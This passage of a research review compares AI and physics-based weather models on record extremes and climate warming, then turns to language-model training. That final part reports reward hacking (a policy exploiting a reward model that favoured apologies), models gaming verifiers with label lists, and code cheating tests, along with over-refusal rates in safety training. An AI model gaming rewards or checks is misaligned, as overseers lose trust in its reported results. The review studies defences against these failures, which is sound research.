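For heat, the AI models do better when forecasts are scored against ERA5, and HRES does better when they are scored against HRES-fc0. Neither reference is neutral, because each forecast starts from one of them. Zhang and colleagues scored each model against its own reference, which gives 0.87 for HRES and about 1.4 for the AI models.

That 0.87 is even lower than HRES's error over all days, 0.96, probably because the events were selected using ERA5. They were records partly because of features peculiar to ERA5, so the values in HRES-fc0 were less extreme, and the selection had little effect on HRES's error. When the heat records were selected using HRES-fc0 instead, HRES's error rose to 1.16.

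The reference data cannot fully explain HRES's advantage over the AI models. HRES had the lowest error on observed wind records regardless of which dataset was used to select the events or measure the errors. Zhang and colleagues' test of operational models used HRES-fc0 as the reference for every model, and HRES still performed best.

### Scores that count every day

A fairer test scores all days, including those when a record was forecast but did not happen. The simplest score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a record is 10%. Always forecasting 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 on average, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On record days alone, the 10% forecast scores 0.81 and the 50% forecast scores 0.25,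 so the exaggerated forecast looks better. The Brier score is called proper because reporting the true probability gives the best expected score over all days.

To include the size of the record, forecasters use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, for z from the record r upwards.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual temperature y is at most z and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above the old record. This score is also proper, and lower is better.

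*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities before comparing them. Its statistical method uses the outcomes that followed similar forecasts from the same model, and requires only that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution of outcomes. After this correction, GraphCast outperformed HRES on monthly records of temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall in 2020, at every lead time from one to ten days.

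This measures how much information the forecasts contain, and it does not penalize the fault that Zhang and colleagues describe. If a model forecast 40.1°C before days that reached 41°C and 40.2°C before days that reached 43°C, the correction would recover the right temperatures. A hard cap on the forecasts would still worsen the model's score, because the correction cannot distinguish days with identical forecasts. The correction also uses the outcomes of the test year. If fitted only to the years that define the records, it gives every new record a probability of zero, and all the models score the same.

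Biegert and colleagues also describe a parallel test on 2022, in which every model started from the same data and was scored against the same reference. Selecting cases where a record was observed favoured HRES. With their corrected scores, HRES was still best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones. HRES seems to have had a real advantage over single-valued AI forecasts at short lead times, but the earlier comparison exaggerated it.

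### AI ensembles beyond the record

Newer AI models produce ensemble forecasts, sets of forecasts that together represent the probabilities of different outcomes. These ensembles need no correction before scoring and can be compared directly with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on 2022 weather over land: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. They took the existing records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better than that of IFS-ENS for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

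The AI models had more trouble with wind. Two days ahead, three of them were 16% to 19% better than IFS-ENS, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. For wind speeds two standard deviations beyond the record (measured by how much each month's maximum varies from year to year), U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were almost 5% worse than IFS-ENS ten days ahead. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed better than IFS-ENS throughout.

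For heat, the advantage at two days grew to between 55% and 62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. This is limited evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 combinations of grid cell and time reached that level and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. IFS-ENS predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Even at the record itself, 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from days without a record. Avoiding false alarms is a different skill from predicting how hot a record will be. For cold, the models did improve forecasts of the extremes that happened.

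Another of their results is better evidence against a cap on forecasts at the local record. U-Cast and GenCast-mini predicted heat two standard deviations beyond the record more than twice as often as it occurred, although their training data ended in 2019 and 2018, respectively. This is a fault, but a capped model could not have predicted such heat at all.

Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, on heat in 2022 at lead times of 12 to 120 hours. Three days ahead, the two models' Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than those of IFS-ENS. Statistical correction improved IFS-ENS by 14%, which still left it clearly behind both AI models. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of IFS-ENS, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles.

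These figures use HRES-fc0 as the reference. With ERA5 as the reference, IFS-ENS had better Brier scores for records 72 hours ahead, but the AI models had better ones 84 hours ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On these, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than IFS-ENS at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and WeatherGen was 7% and 16% better. The station measurements are the most independent evidence in the dispute, though both reference datasets also draw on them. The AI models predict record heat better than IFS-ENS but are far from reliable, since about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles.

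### Records that have happened elsewhere

When London broke its July record in 2022, every member of IFS-ENS forecast too low a temperature both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. That heatwave brought the United Kingdom's first 40°C, which is common in many other parts of the world. Zhang and colleagues count a case as extrapolation if it lies outside the past range for its own grid cell, but a global network trains on all the cells together, so a local record, as with floods, may be well inside the range of the whole dataset.

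*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) examines the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was roughly twice the largest amount in the region's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model forecast the event up to eight days ahead. The proposed explanation is that the models had learned from storms with similar dynamics in other regions.

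In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One copy was trained on all the data. Another was trained without the samples containing Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and others without such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

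The copy trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms. The copies trained without them in only one ocean showed promise there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in the other oceans. All the copies were tested on the same storms, so the choice of storms cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence that an AI weather model can fail on weather unlike anything in its training data. But it comes from one older model that gives a single forecast, and the newer ensembles may not fail in the same way.

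A simpler reason AI models can underestimate strong storms is that their training data does too. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with IFS-ENS on 178 tropical cyclones. The model behind WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for the storm's position than IFS-ENS in about 90% of the 41 storms scored in 2025. But it and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. Both AI models had trained on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. Further training on ECMWF's operational data did not remove the bias.

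Better training data may be enough to stop AI models from predicting cyclone winds that are too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on a cyclone database as well as global weather data. It predicts cyclone intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model with a far finer grid. So the errors in earlier AI models don't show that a network needs explicit physics to forecast intensity.

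### Combining the two kinds of model

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that physics-based models remain better for record-breaking events. But only a handful of those papers address such events, and the review excluded preprints. Almost all the evidence on record-breaking events came from models that give a single forecast.

The review gives broader evidence for hybrid forecasts. The most common kind uses machine learning to correct the output of a physics-based model. In one study, this cut rainfall errors by 13% to 16%, with the largest benefit for extreme events. Another kind feeds an AI forecast into a physics-based model. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 3 days ahead when a global physics-based model supplied the weather at its boundaries, and up to 8.5 days ahead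 when Pangu-Weather supplied it. Canada's physics-based model also made better forecasts, and kept the fine detail, when its large-scale winds were steered towards those forecast by GraphCast.

These designs make sense because AI models are good at predicting where weather systems will be, and physics-based models are good at predicting peak intensity. But most of the studies compare a hybrid only with the physics-based model, so they show that learning improves a physical model without testing whether a physical model improves a learned one. Wessel and colleagues found that statistically corrected physics-based forecasts of record heat still scored worse overall than the AI ensembles. In their tests, NeuralGCM, which has a physical core, beat IFS-ENS on most heat thresholds, but its lead on record heat was not statistically significant.

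### A test for weather with no analogue

AI weather models evidently do not need explicit physics to forecast local heat and cold records. The case for explicit physics is stronger for wind, and whether it is needed for weather that has never occurred anywhere remains an open question. AI models still depend on physics indirectly, since they train on ERA5 and most start from a state of the atmosphere that a physics-based system estimated.

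AI weather models might do badly on record-breaking events because they have a limit at the local record, or because they depend on having seen similar weather in training. To decide between these explanations, researchers could take the weather before each event, whether or not it broke a record, and search the training data for similar situations at any place or time of year. Some local records would have close matches elsewhere, and some unfamiliar situations would lead to unremarkable temperatures and winds. Models with a limit at the local record should do badly on records even when close matches exist, while models that depend on precedent should do badly on unfamiliar weather even when it breaks no record.

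Similarity is hard to measure in a system with so many variables, so the test also needs training runs like those of Sun and colleagues. One copy of a modern ensemble would train on everything, another without a type of event in one region, and a third without that type anywhere. A fourth would train without the same amount of ordinary weather, to show how much of any decline comes from having less data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) takes a similar approach with a network that generates rainstorms. The paper withholds the most extreme storms from training because a random split would leave equally extreme ones in both the training and test sets.

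Every copy, a physics-based ensemble and a hybrid should forecast the same periods, including days that looked dangerous but passed without a record. Proper scores should compare these forecasts with station measurements. If the AI ensemble's scores got much worse only when the event was missing worldwide, and the hybrid trained on the same reduced data kept its skill, that would be good evidence that physical structure helps.

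## Whether a physical core helps in a warmer climate

Forecasters can check a weather model within days, but no measurements exist from a world several degrees warmer than today's, so every model of that climate has to extrapolate. Supporters of hybrid models argue that the equations for air motion remain valid in a warmer climate, so a model that solves them should make smaller errors. Others expect a purely learned model to do as well if its training data are broad enough.

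The standard test is to raise the sea surface temperature by the same amount everywhere, usually 2 or 4 K, and calculate how the atmosphere responds. Physics-based models agree on the main features. Land warms more than the sea, the upper air in the tropics warms more than the air near the surface, and global rainfall increases by about 3% per kelvin of warming.

### How NeuralGCM works

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, describe the hybrid model at the centre of this dispute. It represents the atmosphere by the wind, temperature, water vapour, cloud water and cloud ice at each point of a grid, plus the pressure at the surface. To move forward in time, it repeats three steps:

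1. A solver calculates how large-scale winds, pressure, gravity and the Earth's rotation change these quantities.
2. A network estimates the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds and turbulence, and of radiation. It treats one vertical column of air at a time and uses the same weights for every column.
3. The model adds the two rates of change and advances the state.

During training, the model first makes six-hour forecasts, then forecasts of up to five days. The training algorithm compares them with ERA5 and works backwards through every step, including the solver's, to adjust the network. The network therefore learns to avoid errors that would grow after the winds spread them. Researchers usually trained the networks in earlier hybrids separately, which could make the combined model drift or become unstable.

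Only the solver has a physical basis for extrapolating. The network receives temperature and specific humidity, not the climate-invariant inputs described earlier, and it has no input for carbon dioxide.

The extra warming over land shows how the solver and the network depend on each other. If the sea surface warms by 2 K, the air several kilometres up might warm by 3 K, because moister air releases more heat as it rises and its vapour condenses. Winds spread this warming over the continents. In dry, well-mixed air, temperature falls with height at a fixed 9.8 K per kilometre, so the surface of a very dry region would also warm by about 3 K. The solver can spread the warming correctly, but the network has to produce the right amount of it aloft.

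### Tests at 1 to 4 K

To check whether forecasts got worse further from the training period, Kochkov and colleagues trained NeuralGCM and GraphCast on data up to 2017 and tested them on 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's errors tended to grow over those years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. They also tested NeuralGCM with a warmer sea. Its response was broadly like that of a physics-based model at 1 or 2 K of warming, but unrealistic at 4 K.

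*The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Zhang and Merlis, 2025) compared NeuralGCM at +2 K with two purely learned models, ACE2 and cBottle, using the physics-based model AM4 as the reference. ACE2 steps forward in time, as NeuralGCM does, while cBottle generates each state of the atmosphere separately from the sea temperatures. NeuralGCM reproduced the extra warming over land and in the upper tropical air. ACE2 warmed some land and cooled the rest, and cBottle warmed the land too little. NeuralGCM's high-level winds also strengthened in a way consistent with its temperature changes, whereas the wind changes in the learned models bore little relation to physics.

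Zhang and Merlis take this consistency between wind and temperature as evidence that the solver helps, but say that differences in training may also explain NeuralGCM's more accurate temperatures aloft. The rainfall results add little evidence for the solver, since all three models produced roughly the right global increase. NeuralGCM also became unstable at +2 K with one set of sea temperatures, and the researchers had to switch to another.

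In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran NeuralGCM for much longer. They ran three 36-year simulations at each of +2 K and +4 K, and 20 one-year simulations at each level from +1 K to +4 K. The table shows the global response per kelvin of sea warming.

| | Air near the surface (K) | Rainfall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven physics-based models, +4 K | 1.05 | 3.44 |
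| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +2 K | 0.97 | 4.20 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +4 K | 0.75 | 4.08 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +1 K | 1.01 | 3.80 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +2 K | 0.94 | 3.84 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +3 K | 0.89 | 3.82 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +4 K | 0.89 | 3.68 |

Chen and colleagues average the two 36-year temperature results to 0.86 K of air warming per 1 K of sea warming, and call this close to the physics-based models. The average does not show how quickly the response weakens. Multiplying each result by the sea warming gives 1.94 K of air warming when the sea warmed by 2 K, but only 3.0 K when it warmed by 4 K, compared with 4.2 K in the physics-based models. The second 2 K of sea warming therefore added about half as much air warming as the first.

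Part of the shortfall probably comes from the land. NeuralGCM has no soil that can dry out, so the exchange of heat and moisture between land and air stays as it is today. *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (2024) simulated a future version of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave and found that NeuralGCM warmed about as much as a physics-based model with present-day land, but less than one with future land. The lack of soil drying doesn't obviously explain why the response weakens so much between 2 and 4 K. A network whose output levels off outside its training range would produce that pattern, but nobody has isolated the cause.

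The errors were larger higher up. NeuralGCM's warming pattern had a correlation of 0.62 with that of the physics-based models up to about 16 km, and 0.39 when Chen and colleagues included the air above. The lower stratosphere cooled too much over the tropics, and the air above about 10 km warmed too much at higher latitudes.

The missing carbon dioxide input helps to explain the stratospheric cooling. In recent decades, the sea warmed while rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss cooled the stratosphere. A model that receives only sea temperatures can learn to associate a warmer sea with a colder stratosphere, and will then predict a cooler stratosphere in a test that warms only the sea.

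Solving the right equations did not prevent errors in NeuralGCM's winds. In the physics-based models, the belt of strong westerly winds in each hemisphere moved 0.38° towards the pole per kelvin. NeuralGCM's northern belt had no statistically significant shift, and its southern belt moved 0.64° towards the equator. A solver calculates the motion that follows from a given pattern of heating, so it cannot correct the network's errors in that heating.

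PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, reports that another hybrid did better. This physics-based climate model, with a learned scheme for clouds and convection, closely matched a more detailed model at +4 K without any training data from a warmer climate. A learned component can therefore extrapolate in some designs, although the convection networks of Beucler and colleagues needed climate-invariant inputs to do so.

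### Learned models with the same training data

The comparison by Zhang and Merlis does not isolate the effect of the solver, because the models had trained on different years and ACE2 had carbon dioxide as an input. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) simulated 1981 to 2014 with measured sea temperatures but constant carbon dioxide, and the land no longer warmed in ACE2. In physics-based models with constant external influences, the land still warmed by 0.60 K, compared with 0.90 K when those influences changed too. ACE2 had learned to use carbon dioxide as a shortcut for predicting land warming. Zhang and Merlis also kept carbon dioxide constant, so ACE2's poor result may reflect this shortcut as much as the lack of a solver.

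The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) removed most of these differences. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models. Nearly all were trained on ERA5 data from years within 1979–2014, and none has carbon dioxide as an input. All eight need land areas in the sea temperature map to have some value, but they fill in that value in different ways.

| Model | Type | Input over land | Land response at +4 K |
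|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (high-resolution output) | hybrid | learned values | warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | learned | sea temperatures extended inland, also raised by 4 K | warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | learned | constant | warms, but no more than the sea |
| cBottle, MD-1.5 | learned | constant | cools |
| ACE2.1 | learned | its own land temperature | cools |

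DLESyM came about as close to the physics-based reference as NeuralGCM, so a solver isn't necessary for realistic warming at the surface. But DLESyM's input already contained 4 K of warming over land, which may have made the task easier. Henn and colleagues doubt that the land inputs explain all the differences between models, since models given constant values over land responded in opposite ways.

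ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM are the fairest pair for judging the solver, because neither needed artificial sea temperatures over land. NeuralGCM does better, but the two models also differ in resolution, training loss and use of random noise.

The models divided the same way in the years after the training period. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models followed the global warming of 2015 to 2024 fairly well, while the other three fell behind. (DLESyM's training data ran to mid-2016, which gave it a small advantage.) The models also disagreed more at +2 K. The variance in land temperature between five of them rose from 0.73 to 1.42 K² (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*).

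### Putting the warmer climate in the training data

ACE can respond accurately at +4 K without a solver if its training data are suitable. An earlier version was trained on simulations of the past, in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together, and it simulated cooling over land at +4 K. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) therefore trained ACE on nine five-year simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based model, in which the sea warmed by 1 K a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a random level every 30 days.

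They combined these with simulations of the past and of climates with up to four times the recent carbon dioxide level. The new version's response at +4 K had a typical error of 0.22 K compared with SHiELD's. The same network without the random carbon dioxide data did clearly worse, so most of the improvement came from that data. Making the model conserve energy exactly had no clear effect on this test.

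But the new version's training data included seas up to 5 K warmer, so unlike NeuralGCM, it did not have to extrapolate to sea temperatures 4 K warmer. It learned the physics of the warmer climate from SHiELD, along with SHiELD's errors. This is good evidence for learning from broad data when a trusted simulator can supply them, but it does not show that a learned model can predict a warmer climate from measurements of the present one.

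### What the physics-based models may have wrong

Every result at +2 K or +4 K is a comparison with physics-based models, which also approximate clouds and convection. Zhang and Merlis used the same atmospheric model as their reference as the AIMIP researchers did. Chen and colleagues used seven reference models, but climate models often share methods and code, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent measurements would be.

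Baxter and colleagues found direct evidence of an error shared by physics-based models. Between 1981 and 2014, the upper tropical air warmed almost twice as much in these models as in ERA5, even when they were given the correct sea temperatures. One version of NeuralGCM matched ERA5 closely, while the version trained for AIMIP warmed more, like the physics-based models. Both versions contain a solver, so the difference must come mainly from what they learned and how. The AIMIP version looks better by the standard of the +4 K tests, but the other version looks better when compared with the measured trend.

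A model can reproduce its training data for the wrong reasons, so matching past measurements isn't enough either. The winds high above the equator reverse direction roughly every 14 months. cBottle's winds there had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones during its training period and −0.1 afterwards.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could isolate the solver's effect by training pairs of models that differ only in whether a solver or a network moves the air. Both models in each pair would train on a physics-based simulation of recent decades, then predict the same simulator's climate under 2 K and 4 K of warming, where the right answer is known. A third model with a solver and climate-invariant inputs would show how much of the remaining error comes from the column network.

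Researchers should repeat the test with several simulators that respond differently to warming. If the solver lets the hybrid learn how each simulated atmosphere works, it should reproduce those differences. If the hybrid gives nearly the same answer for all of them, its agreement with any one simulator is partly luck.

Such a test would show whether the method works on simulated atmospheres, but measurements are needed to be confident that it works on the real one. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) trains models on data from 1979 to 1988 and tests them on data from 2019 to 2025. It also finds that training on cool seasons and testing on warm ones is a useful substitute where the signal of climate change is strong enough. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) uses conditions from about 6,000 years ago to test how a learned ocean model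 responds to unfamiliar conditions, but that period was chosen because it stays within the range of the training data.

New measurements will extend that range only slowly. Land warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014, about 0.3 K a decade, so for a long time evidence about 4 K of warming will have to come mainly from simulations.

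## Whether built-in limits help when AI systems are trained and used

When a language model is trained, an algorithm searches for outputs that score well, including ones that the scoring system overrates, whereas unfamiliar floods and heatwaves arise regardless of where a forecasting model is weak. Advocates of built-in limits argue that a property guaranteed for every input also holds for the inputs that such a search finds. Others worry that every limit still permits some errors, and that the search will find them.

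### Training against a learned score

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training adjusts the scores so that

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the sigmoid, matches the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂. A lead of 3 points therefore stands for a 95% chance.

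The language model, or policy, then writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from its starting state. In theory, the best trade-off makes the probability of each answer proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(r/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Two extra points raise an answer's probability by the same factor whether they reflect quality or a mistake by the reward model.

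The reward model learned from earlier answers, and the policy's new answers gradually move outside the range of that training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the policy moves toward answers that the reward model scores less reliably, and further training amplifies the errors there. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept apologising, and training collapsed. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the answers improving.

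### Bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the raw score with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of an answer that the starting model gave to the same prompt. Raising the lead over that answer from 0 to 3 raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.953. Going from 3 to 8 raises it only to 0.9997.

The bound keeps the answers in the same order, so it weakens the incentive to seek high scores without removing it. With β = 0.005, the value used in the main experiments, the formula above multiplies the probability of an answer with a lead of 8, relative to one with a lead of 3, by e^1000 for raw scores and by about 12,000 for bounded scores, though real training stops well short of both factors.

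Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model agreed with the recorded preference on about 70% of test pairs. Another language model then judged the trained policy's answers against the starting model's, with a correction for length. The table also lists scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
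|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped near the running average | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits were one standard deviation above and below the running average, so they could rise with the scores. A fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking. When Fu and colleagues trained for twice as long, the win rates of the two runners-up fell, while the sigmoid's win rate stayed fairly stable.

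The position of the bound matters too. A steeper sigmoid centred on a lead of 3 is equally bounded, but training with it led to reward hacking. The reward model's implied chance of winning matched the judged win rate only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4. The shifted curve therefore increases the reward most for improvements where the scores are already unreliable.

The benefit also depends on the training method. The main experiments used PPO, which trains an extra network to predict future reward. Bounding the reward keeps that network's targets from growing without limit. GRPO has no such network. It scores several answers to the same prompt, then subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Two answers with leads of 3 and 8 become −1 and 1 whether or not the sigmoid is applied first. With more answers, the sigmoid still changes the relative spacing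 of the scores, but the rescaling undoes much of the compression. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO magnified tiny gaps between scores in image generation. With one reward model, the scores kept rising while image quality collapsed after about 160 steps.

Under GRPO, the win rate of Llama3.1-8B fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better without the sigmoid (84% versus 81%). Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method barely improves the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit is that it gives developers more time to stop training before quality falls.

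A later paper, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found no clear benefit from bounds. It tried five clipping ranges on school mathematics, and accuracy was between 52% and 58%, compared with 58% without clipping. The method keeps training the reward model alongside the policy, so the policy has less chance to leave the range the reward model was trained on.

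### Lost distinctions among good answers

If the reward model correctly gives one answer a lead of 8 and another a lead of 3, the sigmoid hides most of the difference. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this could be harmful. Suppose the quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. By the paper's formula, perfect scores lead to an average quality of 0.900. Scores that rank the worst half of the answers in reverse order lower the average only to 0.898, while scores that reverse the best half lower it to 0.595.

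They therefore try to improve the high scores instead of flattening them. For each prompt, a language model writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) and refines it by comparing strong answers. Refining with four varied pairs of strong answers raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts and from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical ones. The model that wrote the rubrics also judged these comparisons, but scores on a separate medical benchmark rose as well, from 0.300 to 0.351.

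Both groups attribute the damage to errors among the highest-scoring answers. A bound works better when developers cannot check those scores, but it becomes a handicap as the scores become more accurate. Even a coarse distinction between reward sizes can help. In *PaTaRM* (2025), which studies how reward models themselves are trained, a fixed reward for any correct ranking led to reward hacking, while a slightly larger reward for clear margins prevented it.

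### Adding rules to a learned score

Developers can state some of what they want as rules. OpenAI's early version of this idea appears in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer contains judgmental language. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the total reward was

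learned score + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where the φ are features based on these probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights w so that ideal answers outranked flawed ones.

In human evaluations, a policy trained only to be helpful avoided disallowed content 93.6% of the time and avoided refusing harmless requests 98.1% of the time. Adding human safety labels changed these figures to 100% and 84.7%, while adding the rules instead changed them to 97.3% and 97.0%. Compared with the human labels, the rules made the policy slightly less safe but much less likely to refuse harmless requests, and they required only 518 hand-labelled answers.

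These rules are soft constraints. If an answer loses 3 points for breaking a rule but gains 4 points from the learned score, it still has a higher total score. The rules also depend on a learned grader, which was right about 94% of the time for the largest model tested but only 44% for the smallest.

### Learned scores inside a checker's ranges

A program can check answers in mathematics and code, for example by comparing them with a known solution or running tests. Such checkers make different mistakes from reward models. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. The best checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of the right ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones.

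Their method, HERO, lets the checker choose a range and the reward model choose a position within it. Let s run from 0 for the lowest learned score to 1 for the highest, among answers to the same prompt that received the same verdict. The reward is

−a + 2a·s if the checker rejects the answer, and
1 − b + 2b·s if it accepts the answer.

With a = b = 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. If a + b is less than 1, no learned score can raise a rejected answer above an accepted one. A weighted sum cannot provide this hard constraint on the order.

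After training on 2,000 problems that were easy to check, a small model had these accuracies:

| Reward | Easy-to-check tests (%) | Hard-to-check tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

The gain was smaller when training used problems that were hard to check. HERO then scored 56.5% on the hard-to-check tests, compared with 54.2% for the checker alone. HERO keeps the checker's mistakes, since a right answer that the checker rejects can earn a reward of at most 0.05.

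Much of the benefit comes from prompts on which every answer fails, where GRPO cannot learn from a checker alone. But on these prompts the learned score alone determines the direction of training, and dividing by the standard deviation can greatly amplify the score's small range. So although HERO prevents the learned score from overriding the checker, the policy can still exploit that score when all the answers get the same result from the checker.

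Related methods set similar limits. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025), scores for intermediate steps cannot be positive if the final answer is wrong, or negative if it is right. *VeriGate* (2026) uses learned step scores only when the checker gives no signal. When the researchers trained on the learned score alone, that score rose rapidly while the number of correct answers barely changed.

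### Passing the check without doing the task

A checker can apply its test perfectly and still test the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. The list labels every train correctly, so a checker that tests only the labels accepts it.

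Renaming the trains exposed such answers, because a genuine rule still works with the new names but a list of the old ones does not. GPT-5 passed the original check with such an answer on 4 of 1,000 tasks, and the smaller GPT-5 nano did so on 368. Models that had probably not been trained against checkers never did this, but neither did two that had.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. With the original checker, the scores under the two checks diverged after about 250 steps, reaching a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The stricter checker therefore removed this shortcut, although the experiment covered only one kind of task.

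Developers can also look for loopholes before training, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes, or during it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that runs submitted code in a separate environment, so that changes to the original one cannot affect the tests. A language model then inspects submissions that pass, and those it identifies as cheating earn no reward. The separate environment is a structural limit, but the inspection again relies on a learned judgement that the policy might learn to satisfy.

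### Action filters

Ordinary program code can also limit what a trained system does, whatever its reward. In reinforcement learning, an action filter, or shield, lists the permitted actions in each situation. If the agent chooses an action that is not on the list, the agent must take another, typically the permitted one it rates highest. This resembles the projection layers described earlier, except that it uses a list of allowed actions instead of a region of allowed numbers.

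*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents in a simulated world with slippery ground beside lava. Filtered agents earned high rewards early in training with few accidents. An unfiltered agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava.

The filter relies on an estimate of how dangerous each action is. Suppose it allows routes with at most a 5% chance of an accident, and the estimated chance of slipping is 1% on each of five steps. The total estimated risk is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%, so the filter allows the route. If the true chance is 3% a step, the filter has applied its rule correctly but allowed a route with a 14% risk.

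*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees during training and use when these probabilities are known. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note that the probabilities are seldom known, and use a set of possible probabilities instead. They prove that their filter permits exactly the policies that are safe for the whole set. If the set ran from 1% to 3% in the example, the filter would block the route. The guarantee still fails if the true probabilities lie outside the set, but measurements can at least show how wide the set should be.

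### Agents with permissions set by code

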